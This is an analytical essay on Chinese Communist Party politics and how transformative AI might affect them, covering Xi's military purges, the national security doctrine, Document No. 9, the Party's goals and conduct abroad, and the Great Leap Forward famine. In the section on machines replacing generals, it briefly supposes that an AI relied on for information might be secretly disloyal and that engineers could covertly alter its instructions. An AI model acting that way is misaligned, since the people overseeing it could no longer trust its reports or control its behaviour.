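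The purges barely affected routine operations. Air and sea activity around Taiwan reached record levels in 2025, and the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed about the same. In February, permanent appointees held only 11 of 52 key posts, but acting officers filled another 23. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found in August that new generals had taken over important commands, while acting officers still appeared to hold many other posts. A military staffed this way can continue its current operations, but a blockade or an invasion would test it far more severely.

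The most dangerous effect of the purges may be that Xi hears less bad news. Christensen argues that if Zhang and Liu fell partly because they doubted that the army could meet Xi's goals for 2027, their successors will report only good news. Mao's purge of his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, in 1959 similarly taught officials to withhold bad news. Wuthnow adds that newly promoted generals will be in a weaker position to object if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war.

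### Machines in place of generals

Dependence on subordinates is one of the last checks on a leader whom no court or election can remove. According to John Culver, a Brookings Institution fellow, senior commanders and retired generals besides Xu Qinxian resisted the use of the army in Beijing for weeks in 1989. Over the next three years the leadership replaced six of the seven regional commanders. Culver thinks the present purge will give Xi an army that would not resist in a similar crisis. If he is right, this check is already weakening, even without AI.

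In Egorov and Sonin's model, an able lieutenant is dangerous because a challenger can reward him. Aligned AI could remove much of that danger, because it would accept no reward, however capable it was. The ruler would get the perfect adviser in the top row of the table without the 16 percent risk of falling. He might make fewer disastrous mistakes, and he would be much harder to overthrow. Xi already wants what the army calls an "intelligentized" force, built around AI and other advanced technology. A leader who has lost faith in most of his generals has an obvious reason to want weapons and advisers that obey, although there is no public evidence that this is why Xi wants them.

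Xi might distrust AI just as much. People would still have to train, maintain and guard it, and an engineer who could secretly change its instructions would be in the lieutenant's position. He would know enough to choose when to betray Xi, and a challenger would be ready to pay him. Xi's record gives little reason to think he would trust such people. His purges reached the heads of missile and nuclear companies, and Lin and colleagues think the Rocket Force drew extra scrutiny partly because it controls China's nuclear missiles. The people in charge of a still more powerful technology could expect the same treatment, which might slow their work or drive the best of them away. The AI itself might also be disloyal, and a ruler who relied on it for information might have no independent way to find out.

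These worries could delay the use of AI in command and policing, but they would not restore the influence that officers had in 1989. Such a system would still need engineers and guards, but they would be far fewer than the roughly two million people in China's armed forces and much easier to watch.

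## The doctrine that puts the Party's own security first

The Party has a written doctrine that puts the safety of its rule ahead of other goals, whereas Xi's purges might reflect only his fear of his colleagues. Chinese texts call the doctrine the comprehensive, or holistic, national security concept, and officials at every level have to study it.

### Twenty kinds of security

Xi introduced the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission. The official summary of his speech, *A Holistic View of National Security* (Xi, 2021), names 11 kinds of security. By May 2025, when the government published the white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), there were 20. *China Security and Risk Tracker* (Legarda and Drinhausen, 2025) dates four of the additions to the years since 2022.

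| When the field joined the list | Fields |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Politics, territory, the military, the economy, culture, society, science and technology, information (now cyberspace), ecology, resources, nuclear |
| Between 2014 and 2022 | Overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology |
| Since 2022 | Finance, food, AI, data |

The doctrine gives some fields of security more weight than others. The speech, the white paper and the National Security Law of 2015 share a formula in which the people's security is the purpose, political security the foundation and economic security the basis, with military, cultural and social security in support. Although the formula makes the people's security the purpose, the white paper calls political security the "lifeline" of national security and tells officials to plan security in every other field with it in mind. It defines political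 security as the security of state power and the political system, and above all of the Party's hold on government.

The formula does not settle what officials should do if the people's safety conflicts with the Party's rule. The white paper avoids the question by treating the Party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole". On that view, no such conflict can arise, and anyone who claims there is one is trying to divide the people from the Party.

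The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015, DigiChina translation) is just as broad. Article 2 defines national security as the absence of danger or threat to the regime, sovereignty, unity, territory, public welfare, economic development and "other major State interests", together with the capacity to maintain that condition. The regime comes first in the list, and the last item could cover almost anything.

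### The Soviet collapse and other warnings

In February 1989 Deng Xiaoping told President George H. W. Bush that China needed stability above all else. By the end of that year the army had crushed the protests in Beijing and communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe. Jiang Zemin, the new general secretary, blamed both the protests and the collapses on "historical nihilism", according to Elizabeth Perry of Harvard in *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* (Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues). The Party uses the term for accounts of history that discredit its past and its heroes.

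Chinese scholars in the 1990s also studied the Soviet Union's economic failures, ethnic conflicts and military spending. Martin Dimitrov of Tulane University says they no longer do such research and now mostly blame ideological decay. The change began before Xi took power. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure*, the official view at that time was that the Soviet system was basically stable until Mikhail Gorbachev tried to make it humane, so the Party must never let someone like him take power.

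Xi made this lesson central. In December 2012, a month after taking office, he told officials in Guangdong province that the Soviet party fell partly because its "ideals and convictions wavered", according to The Tech's *World and Nation* (2013). In the journalist Gao Yu's fuller account of the speech, in China Change's *Beijing Observation* (2013), Xi focused on the army, which Soviet reformers had separated from the party. He said that when a few officials seized Gorbachev in 1991 to save the Soviet Union, they had no force to back them, and "nobody was man enough to stand up and resist". A month after the Guangdong speech, Xi told the Central Committee that repudiating Lenin and Stalin had thrown Soviet ideology into chaos, and asked whether the Chinese Party would still be standing if it had completely repudiated Mao, according to the English translation in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in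 Translation* (2019).

Xi has since drawn a second lesson, which is kinder to ordinary people. In January 2021, according to Neil Thomas, he said that the Soviet party had become a privileged group that protected only its own interests. That diagnosis implies that the Party needs honest officials and better living standards as well as censorship. Later that year Xi promoted "common prosperity", a programme against inequality, but the leadership paused it after it alarmed businesses and markets.

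The Party also fears "colour revolutions", the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. Chinese officials regard such protests as Western operations.

### Document No. 9

These fears come together in a notice that the Party's General Office sent to officials on 22 April 2013. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained the text, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) translated it. Document No. 9, as it became known, warns officials against people who promote seven things:

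- Western constitutional democracy, including independent courts and an army that belongs to the state
- "universal values", meaning the claim that Western ideas of freedom and human rights apply to everyone
- civil society
- neoliberalism, which the document equates with complete privatization and an unregulated market
- Western ideas of journalism
- historical nihilism
- doubts about the reforms since 1978 or about whether China is still socialist.

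The last item covers both people who think reform has gone too far and those who think it has not gone far enough. Elsewhere the document criticizes activists who demanded that officials disclose their assets or used the internet to expose corruption. Xi was running his own campaign against corruption at the time, but the activists were pursuing that aim independently of the Party, and the document treats their demands as a way to stir up discontent.

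### From doctrine to daily practice

Xi chairs the National Security Commission, which publishes very little about its work. Its duties include setting security strategy and building the legal system around it, according to the Chinese scholar Jin (2015). China Daily's *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021) records that Xi told the commission in 2018 to build a "loyal and reliable national security force". Because AI is now one of the 20 fields, the commission can claim a role in AI policy alongside the four commissions that deal with technology and reform.

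Local governments do most of the daily work of what officials call stability maintenance. They try to prevent protests, strikes and mass petitions, and to end them quickly when they happen. The white paper describes a "responsibility system" for social stability, under which local leaders are accountable for order in their areas. Since the early 1990s the Party has also applied a "one-vote veto" when assessing officials, so a serious breakdown of order can block an official's promotion however well the local economy has done.

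Suppose builders in a county plan a march over unpaid wages. The county leader can make their employer pay, or he can detain the organisers. Either way there is no march, so a count of incidents doesn't show which he chose. The white paper praises the "Fengqiao model" as a way of settling disputes within the community before they grow. The model is named after a town that Mao held up as an example in 1963. The European Values Center's *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era* describes the same model as Mao-era surveillance and control. Both descriptions can be true, since a neighbourhood official who mediates quarrels also learns who is angry and about what.

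Article 9 of the law gives preference to prevention, and Document No. 9 tells officials to resolve problems "preemptively". Police who prevent risks need only a reason to think that a person might cause trouble later, rather than the evidence of a crime that an investigation requires. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained huge numbers of people on that basis.

Prevention depends on early warnings, but the grading of officials tends to suppress them, because an official whose career depends on the absence of incidents has a strong motive to hide one. Lawmakers evidently expected concealment, since Article 54 forbids officials to delay, omit or falsify security reports, and Article 58 lets local governments go above their immediate superiors when necessary. The purges may be worsening the same information problem in the army.

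### When security conflicts with growth or welfare

The doctrine supports growth. In Legarda and Drinhausen's translation, the white paper calls "not developing" the biggest threat to national security. They take this to show that the Party relies on growth for stability at home as well as for power abroad. As long as growth strengthens the Party, putting security first leads to much the same policies as putting growth first. The two priorities conflict when a policy would make people richer or healthier but reduce the Party's control.

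Victor Shih told Patel that China's leaders refuse to give up control even when their rule is safe. A leadership that cared only about survival would give up some control in that situation. Shih says they would not accept weaker control over the banks or greater independence for scientists. He thinks they will accept some deaths, or a couple of years of slower growth, to keep that control.

His example of the banks is easier to examine. The state controls the banking system, and limits on moving money abroad keep most savings in the country, where deposits earn about 1 percent. Banks then lend to industries the government considers strategic, including firms that may never make a profit. Households lose income this way, and it is hard to believe that a better return on savings would bring down the Party. But cheap credit also financed the high-speed railways and helps fund technology companies,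 so leaders may want control of the banks for development as well as power.

Shih's claim fits the earlier reform period less well. After 1978 the Party let farmers sell crops for themselves, and it let private companies grow until they employed most urban workers. It gave up a great deal of control and got economic growth in return. The claim may therefore apply more to Xi's leadership than to the Party in general.

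Officials reply that security and development do not conflict. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and that security is a precondition for development. In October 2026 the Central Committee again praised the leadership for "ensuring both development and security", Xinhua reported. The white paper cites decades of fast growth without major unrest, and a homicide rate of 0.44 per 100,000 people in 2024. Xi has also argued that many developing countries adopted the Western model after the Cold War and then suffered factional feuds and disorder. Russia's experience lends weight to this argument. The life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, and a government that prevented such a collapse would have saved many lives, even if it censored newspapers to do so.

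This is a good argument for order but a weaker one for a single party's monopoly on power. South Korea and Taiwan moved to democracy from the late 1980s and kept growing. The white paper simply asserts that without political security China is "bound to fall into fragmentation and disarray". Leaders who believe that will accept almost any harm to stay in power.

Even that belief explains the smaller sacrifices in Shih's account only if leaders see every loss of control as a step towards collapse. The white paper comes close to this view. It repeatedly warns that ordinary problems can turn into political ones, and tells officials to block the ways this could happen.

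### How far the doctrine binds

The doctrine binds officials much more tightly than it binds Xi. A county leader who ignores it can lose his job, whereas Xi wrote much of it and can reinterpret it. The law also requires respect for human rights and forbids officials to exceed their powers, but the Party directs the courts that would have to enforce those rules. The texts are not always reliable, either. The white paper claims that the People's Republic has never started a war or conflict, although it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

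The doctrine covers 20 fields, so leaders can also justify almost any decision as a matter of security. Nobody could have predicted from the texts alone that regulators would block DiDi's app in 2021. The doctrine has been a better guide to the general direction of policy. In 2013 ChinaFile's editors were unsure whether Document No. 9 expressed the view of the whole leadership or only of one faction, though a harsh crackdown on lawyers, journalists and academics had already followed it. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) concluded that the document had revealed many of the main themes of Xi's rule.

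### Whether the Party could ever be safe enough

Some official wording suggests that a Party nobody could challenge might feel safe and demand less. In the Hong Kong government's translation, Article 2 requires only that the state be "relatively free from danger", a qualification that DigiChina's translation omits. The white paper also rejects "absolute security" as a goal.

Most of the evidence points the other way. The legal definition includes the capacity to stay secure, so it covers dangers that do not exist yet. The list of fields has nearly doubled in 11 years, and the white paper allows for further changes as the country develops. The white paper describes China as one of the safest countries in the world and cites surveys in which over 90 percent of people trust the government, yet it gives security a higher priority than before and sets out plans to strengthen the whole system by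 2035. It is also specific about foreign threats and much vaguer about domestic ones (von Sydow 2025, *Sources of instability*), which makes the domestic threats hard to declare defeated.

Given Xi's reading of history, the Party is unlikely to feel safe. In 2018 he told senior officials that without vigilance "even the most powerful of regimes can come to an end". He has also said that the Soviet party took power with 200,000 members and lost it with nearly 20 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*. That party had nuclear weapons and, until its last years, no organised rival. In Xi's account, it fell because its members stopped believing in it and its own leader dissolved it. A decisive advantage in AI would protect the Chinese Party from foreign armies and mass protests, but a leader guided by the Soviet collapse would still have to watch the Party's own members.

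## The Party's long-term goals and its conduct abroad

The doctrine of political security covers what officials should prevent. Party leaders also describe what they want to build, sometimes with target dates. These goals are a guide to what they might do with power once they felt safe enough to use it for purposes other than political security.

### Goals with dates and goals without

National rejuvenation means restoring China to wealth, strength and unity by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. At the 2017 Party congress, Xi divided the remaining time into two stages. By 2035, China and its army should have "basically" modernised. At the next congress, he added that income per head should match that of a mid-level developed country by the same date. By mid-century, the army should be "world-class" and China should be "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and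 international influence". Xi has not said how much influence would be enough or whether China could share global leadership with another country, so nobody can check that goal the way statisticians can check the income target.

Unification with Taiwan is the most concrete goal, since everyone would know if it had happened. Xi calls it a requirement of rejuvenation, which implies a deadline of 2049, though he has never publicly set a date. A 2005 law allows force if Taiwan secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification are "completely exhausted", and lets Beijing decide when they are. The terms for Taiwan's 23 million people have become vaguer. The government promised in its 1993 and 2000 white papers not to station troops or administrators on the island, but left that promise out of the 2022 version. *After the Invasion* (Blanchette and McGregor, 2026) describes a 2024 paper in which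 scholars at a Xiamen think tank urged Beijing to set up a shadow government for Taiwan at once.

Xi wants to achieve common prosperity, the programme to reduce inequality, by mid-century as well. In a 2021 article he said income gaps should narrow to a "reasonable" range, but gave no figure. He also warned against "welfarism" that supports lazy people. If machines did most of the work, payments to people without jobs would be the obvious way to share the proceeds, so a leader with Xi's view of welfare would have to change his mind or find another way.

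Communism remains the Party's ultimate ideal. Xinhua reported that the Central Committee invoked it again in October 2026, alongside national rejuvenation and the people's happiness. The Party has set no date for achieving communism, and its constitution places China in the "primary stage of socialism", which is supposed to last more than a hundred years.

The Party offers the rest of the world a "community with a shared future for mankind". Xi took up the phrase in 2013, and it entered the state constitution in 2018. It stands for lasting peace, security for all, shared prosperity, openness and a clean environment. The proposed community has no membership rules or voting system, and there is no way to tell whether it exists yet. The firmest element of the proposal is respect for each state's sovereignty and choice of political system, which protects governments more than the people who live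 under them.

### Xi's offer to share AI

Xi applied these ideas to AI in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi 2026), he called for open development and open-source software, AI that stays "secure and controllable", respect for the diversity of civilisations, and an important role for the United Nations in making global rules. He said that development should be a symphony rather than one country's solo, and warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

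China promised developing countries that over five years it would provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, build AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and BRICS, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. Xi also welcomed the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement the day before, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026).

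This is useful help on the scale of an ordinary aid programme. A thousand training places a year across the whole developing world is very little compared with what transformative AI would produce. A year earlier, the conference had called AI "an international public good" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Xi did not promise other countries a share of the profits, guaranteed access to the most advanced models or a vote on how China uses its own. The free release of model weights by companies such as Moonshot is probably worth more to poor countries than the training places, but he did not promise that the releases would continue as models became more powerful.

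Xi objected to governments that stretch "the national security concept" to cover AI, presumably with American limits on chip exports in mind, although his own doctrine lists AI among its 20 fields of security. He also insisted that AI must always remain under human control. In the closing lines of the Chinese text, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi 2026), he said that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. This is a clear commitment to aligned AI, but it does not specify which humans would be in control.

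### Two readings of China's ambitions

Scholars disagree about how far the Party's aims reach. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, makes the best-known case for large ambitions in *The long game* (Doshi 2021). He argues that since the end of the Cold War the Party has followed a strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and then worldwide.

Doshi built a database of Party texts, including leaders' memoirs and daily records of senior officials, some of which he found in bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong. To show that a grand strategy exists, he looks for the idea in authoritative texts, institutions able to carry it out, and behaviour that fits it. He finds three phases, each beginning when Chinese leaders changed their view of American power.

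After the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China tried to blunt American power over it. The navy put off buying aircraft carriers, which are expensive and easy to hit, and bought mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. China joined regional organisations partly to stall them. After the financial crisis of 2008, it began to build its own order in Asia, with carriers, overseas bases and a new development bank. Since 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump won the American presidency, it has tried to do the same globally.

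Doshi's best evidence is the timing, because military, diplomatic and economic policy all shifted at about the same moments. It is less clear that the shifts add up to a plan for world leadership. Fear of the American navy alone could explain why China bought mines and submarines, and growing wealth could explain why it bought carriers. Doshi's picture of 2049 goes beyond what his documents support. He expects American forces to have left Japan and Korea, neighbours to defer to Beijing, and China to hold "partial hegemony" over much of the developing world. His most vivid line, about the United States declining into something like a Latin American republic that lives off commodities and tourism, comes from an American essayist.

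*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan 2025) argues the opposite, that China is a status quo power with limited aims that have barely changed since the Qing dynasty. The three political scientists used computer-assisted text analysis on some 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches, and tracked the phrases "struggle", "the East is rising and the West is declining", and "no intention to replace the United States". Their shorter essay, *What China Doesn’t Want* (2025), reports that the phrase about East and West, which alarms many in Washington, had appeared in only 32 articles in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. Cooperation was the main theme of the 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States. In 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, they found no stated wish for China to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

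But the Party would be unlikely to announce such a wish, so its official language would look much the same whether or not China had hidden ambitions. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent notes in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"* (2026) that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang, Wong and Chan answer that schoolbooks and newspapers carry the same message, so it is at least what the Party wants its own citizens to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter article defending them, adds that a message repeated to 1.4 billion people is politically harder to contradict openly. That may be true, though a party that controls the press can also change the message, and a reader of the newsletter pointed out that rising empires have usually talked about protecting trade or recovering lost land.

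Counting words also misses indirect criticism. In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026), a set of replies to the article, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall note that Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms rather than by name. The meaning of stock phrases matters too. Kang, Wong and Chan stress that Xi's 2021 speech on the Party's centenary contained no call for global leadership, but the speech did call for a community with a shared future, which Doshi regards as a foundation of the Chinese order to come. The mid-century target of being "a global leader" is also hard to reconcile with the claim that such ambitions are largely absent, even if being one leader among several would meet that target.

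Doshi's side also has a problem, which Minran Liu of the University of Queensland raises in *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations. Liu asks what evidence would persuade people that China does not seek dominance. If people count a military build-up, anger at American deployments and fear of containment all as proof of ambition, no evidence could count against that conclusion.

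Several specialists hold positions in between. Kuo (2025) summarises two of these on his podcast, in *What Does China Want?*. Jessica Chen Weiss thinks the Party mainly wants a world in which its own system is safe, and Ali Wyne calls China "selectively revisionist". Kuo also quotes Da Wei of Tsinghua University, who doubts that China is eager to replace the United States as the leading country and says it lacks the capability anyway. Transformative AI might supply that capability, so a forecast has to rest only on how eager China is to take the lead.

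### Wars and border settlements

Conduct is harder to fake than speeches. Since 1949 the People's Republic has fought four wars or major border conflicts with other states.

| Year | Opponent | What China did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | American-led UN forces in Korea | Sent a large army as UN troops neared the Chinese border | Armistice in 1953; Chinese troops left by 1958 |
| 1962 | India | Overran Indian positions in the disputed Himalayas | Ceasefire after a month; China withdrew in the east and kept the western area it claimed |
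| 1969 | Soviet Union | Ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island | Months of clashes, then talks; later treaties settled the border |
| 1979 | Vietnam | Invaded to punish Vietnam for toppling Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government | Withdrew after about a month |

China did not try to annex or permanently govern the other country in any of these cases. It was also willing to confront stronger countries when it was weak. Mao fought the United States before China had a nuclear weapon, and provoked the Soviet Union when China had only a few. China has fought no war since 1979, even as its economy and armed forces have grown enormously, although clashes with Vietnam in 1988 and India in 2020 killed dozens of soldiers. This is good evidence for Kang, Wong and Chan's prediction that China's aims will stay the same as its power grows.

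Even the early wars had partly domestic motives. Denny Roy of the East-West Center argues in Asia Times that Mao entered the Korean War largely because he feared that his new government would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. A Party that puts its own security first can therefore endanger its neighbours even if it doesn't want their land.

The list also leaves out places that the Party regards as Chinese. The Party's army took Tibet in 1950, after Tibetans had governed themselves for nearly four decades. The claim that China's aims are limited depends on accepting Beijing's view of what counts as China, and people in Taiwan have the most to lose from that view.

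Elsewhere China has often settled for less than it claimed. In the early 1960s it gave North Korea more than 500 square kilometres around Mount Baekdu, according to Kang and colleagues, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. It does not claim most of the nearly four million square kilometres that the Qing dynasty lost, in what are now Mongolia, Russia and Central Asia. In a 2005 study Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had compromised in 17.

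Fravel's explanation for China's compromises is less reassuring than his count of them. He argues that China mostly compromised when its leaders faced trouble at home, such as the revolt in Tibet or the aftermath of the 1989 protests, and needed neighbours' help or at least their neutrality. If AI ended the threat of unrest, it would also remove that reason to compromise.

### Pressure short of war

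China's present disputes are mostly at sea. The line it draws around most of the South China Sea comes from a map that the Nationalist government published in 1948, before the Party took power. The Party later dropped two of the line's eleven dashes as a gesture to North Vietnam. From 2013 China built artificial islands on disputed reefs, which gave it a new means of enforcing the claim. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China did not intend to militarise them, but within three years it had put missiles there. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights within the line, and China rejected the ruling.

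Roy thinks the age of such claims doesn't matter, because a fallen empire left so many of them that a strong China has little need to invent more and can simply enforce the ones it inherited. His examples include military construction near the Indian border, patrols around islands that Japan controls, and growing pressure on Taiwan. One of the replies in Doshi and colleagues similarly says that China's tolerance of risk has risen with its capabilities. Both sides could accept this account, and it supports the forecast that, with much more power, the Party would first press the claims it already has, above all to Taiwan.

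It also expects deference on matters unrelated to territory. In 2010, after Singapore had raised the South China Sea at a regional meeting, Foreign Minister Yang Jiechi said that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries", as the former Singaporean diplomat Kausikan (2025) recounts. China restricted Australian exports after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Roy calls the danger for most of Asia "Finlandization", in which neighbours would keep their independence but Beijing would have a veto over their policies. The term comes from Finland's careful deference to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

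The Party also targets individuals abroad. Chinese agents have pressed fugitives and critics to return or keep quiet, often by threatening their relatives in China. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over one such campaign, against a former Chinese official living in New Jersey. Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, judged in 2021 that China's campaign of this kind was the most sophisticated and wide-ranging of any government's. Finding and frightening someone in another country now takes agents, informants and time. AI could do much of that work with fewer people and in less time, and the target's own government would find it harder to stop if China were far stronger.

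### Whether restraint would outlast weakness

Some opponents of an AI race argue that fears of Chinese world rule have little basis, because China has no missionary tradition. The United States, the Soviet Union and the European empires overthrew distant governments to spread their beliefs. China has one acknowledged military base abroad, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has hundreds of bases and dozens of allies. China spends about 1.7 percent of its national income on its armed forces, by the usual estimates, and the United States about twice that share. Henry Kissinger wrote in *On China* that Americans feel obliged to spread their values, whereas China considers its civilisation exceptional but does not seek converts. On this view, the Party would use transformative AI to make itself impossible to overthrow and would otherwise leave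 distant countries alone.

The argument is strongest for the decades since 1978. Under Mao, the Party armed and trained communist insurgents in Burma, Thailand and Malaya and backed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Deng wound down most of this support because it was hurting relations with neighbours he wanted to trade with. The restraint is therefore a policy that leaders could reverse, and it owes less to ancient culture than Kissinger's contrast implies. China's military presence abroad is growing slowly. In 2025, China and Cambodia opened a joint support and training centre at Cambodia's Ream naval base.

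A more general reply is that weak countries look peaceful because they have no choice. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a rich country with a tiny army and no interest in other continents, but within five years it had taken the Philippines. In China's case, Doshi's documents show that Party leaders explicitly linked the old guideline of "hiding capabilities and biding time" to the balance of power with the United States, so good behaviour under that guideline is weak evidence of what they would do without an American fleet nearby.

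China's treatment of much weaker neighbours is a better test, since it has been the stronger party for decades. The results are mixed. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and was once part of the Qing empire, and China has left its borders alone, though Russia would have objected to anything else. Bhutan is weaker still. Roy says China has built infrastructure on disputed land there to punish the country for sheltering Tibetan refugees, and has added to its territorial claims.

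Nuclear policy raises a similar difficulty. China promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances, and has repeated the promise since. It kept a small arsenal for half a century, consistent with the pledge. The arsenal is now growing fast. This does not break the pledge, but whether China would keep its promise now matters more. If China had a decisive advantage in AI, it might not need nuclear threats at all, and the pledge would then do little to restrain it.

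In 1974 Deng told the United Nations that if China ever became a superpower and played the tyrant, the peoples of the world should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (Mattis 2021), a review of Doshi's book, opens with the speech. Deng's pledge depended on other countries being able to act on it, and they could not if China held a decisive advantage.

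### What the goals leave open after 2049

The Party's goals with set dates extend only to mid-century, and transformative AI could make some of them obsolete much sooner. Liu doubts that the leadership has a fixed plan for 2049, since intentions change with circumstances. The only official goal beyond then is communism, which Marx described as a society rich enough to give to each according to need. He also expected the state to disappear, and Mao wrote in 1949 that political parties, including the Communist Party, would eventually disappear too. AI might provide the wealth, but a leadership that treats any loss of control as a danger is unlikely to let the state or the Party disappear.

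Foreigners have no clear place in these plans. Rejuvenation is for the Chinese nation, and the shared future is a relationship among states. A Kenyan farmer would benefit if the Party was generous to Kenya's government and that government passed the benefits on. She would have no claim of her own against Beijing, and once the Party no longer needed Kenya's minerals or its vote at the United Nations, it would have less reason to be generous.

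The Party supports diversity of values between countries much more than within them. Xi said in Shanghai that AI must not erode the uniqueness of national cultures, and that "humanity's common values" should shape it. The official list of those values includes democracy and freedom, but each government decides what the words mean, and Document No. 9 shows how narrowly the Party interprets them at home. A world run on this principle could contain many civilisations, with each government permitting only one interpretation of its own.

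Space has so far been a matter of exploration, prestige and security. China and Russia plan to build a research station on the Moon by about 2035. China has joined the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids states to claim territory beyond Earth but is unclear about who owns what they mine there. If AI made it possible to settle or industrialise other worlds, the Party's published goals would give little guidance on whether other countries should get a share.

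They offer even less on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. Xi asked his audience how people should "get along with thinking machines", then called AI a tool that must always stay under human control. He did not consider whether such a machine could be harmed.

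## The Great Leap Forward famine

In November 1957 Mao Zedong announced that China would overtake Britain in 15 years. He had enough authority to make the whole country try, and the attempt led to the deadliest famine in recorded history. The famine is the most extreme example of what happened when nobody around the Party's leader could stop him from pursuing a goal.

### From the communes to the first hunger

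The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. Officials collected a quota from each area after the autumn harvest, mainly to feed the cities. Critics of this system had learned to keep quiet. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Party and then punished the people who offered it. The punishment, known as the Anti-Rightist Campaign, branded about half a million people as enemies, many of them local officials, often for objecting to grain policy. Early in 1958 Mao attacked senior colleagues who wanted slower growth, and made Premier Zhou Enlai and the economic planner Chen Yun confess to excessive caution.

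The Great Leap Forward began in 1958. The Party merged farms into people's communes, which took over the land and the food stores and fed villagers in communal kitchens. About 41 million workers left farming, many of them to make iron and steel. Officials competed to announce record harvests, known as "satellites" after the Soviet Sputnik. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces the competition from 8 June, when a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare. By 5 September the highest claim for rice was about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than 60 times the average Chinese yield today.

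The leaders knew such figures were inflated, but not by how much. In November the vice premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Mao had been worrying about what to do with the surplus and proposed planting less, so the area sown with grain fell by about 10 percent in 1959.

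### Lushan and the second leap

By the spring of 1959 parts of the countryside were hungry, and Mao had begun to rein in some of the Leap's excesses. In July the leaders met at Lushan, partly to continue this correction. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap's radicalism and false reports. Mao treated the letter as an attack on his leadership and dismissed him. A campaign against "right opportunists" followed, and officials who had been correcting the Leap's mistakes went back to promoting it. The New Republic's *The Monster* puts the number purged during the Leap at 3.6 million.

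The 1959 harvest was 15 percent smaller than the previous one, but the state took more grain than in 1958 and exported 4.16 million tonnes, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died of the famine in 1959, 10 million in 1960 and 2 million in 1961. Their total is at the low end of serious estimates, but there is little doubt about the timing.

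The government began a partial retreat in the summer of 1960. In October Mao received reports from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people had died and local leaders had stopped refugees from leaving to keep the news from spreading. In 1961 the government imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain, sent workers back to their villages and let families cook at home again. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, did not learn how bad the famine was until he visited his home province that spring. Villagers told him that the disaster was three parts nature and seven parts man, and he repeated the phrase to colleagues. Mao's standing suffered, and in 1966 he launched the Cultural Revolution partly to remove Liu, who died in custody.

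### How false reports emptied the village stores

The information problem is the tendency of subordinates to hide bad news from a ruler who can punish them. In 1958 a village leader who reported a poor harvest risked a charge of rightism, so he added a little to the figure. Officials in the commune, county, prefecture and province had the same reason to add more. If each of the five levels added only 10 percent, the total reaching Beijing would be 61 percent too high. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) cites a national overstatement of 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959.

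Grain quotas depended on those reports. The government meant to leave villagers enough for food and seed and take 80 to 90 percent of the rest. In a hypothetical county of 100,000 people, each person needs 240 kilograms of grain a year, including seed, and the state takes 80 percent of any surplus.

| Year and report | True harvest (tonnes) | Reported harvest (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Left per person (kg) |
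|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year, honest | 30,000 | 30,000 | 4,800 | 252 |
| Normal year, inflated | 30,000 | 40,000 | 12,800 | 172 |
| Poor year, honest | 25,500 | 25,500 | 1,200 | 243 |
| Poor year, inflated | 25,500 | 40,000 | 12,800 | 127 |

With honest reports, each villager loses only 9 kilograms in a poor harvest, because the quota shrinks with the crop. When reports are inflated, villagers are left with close to 165 kilograms each even in a normal year, and with far less in a poor one. The official minimum ration for a city adult who did little physical work was 165 kilograms.

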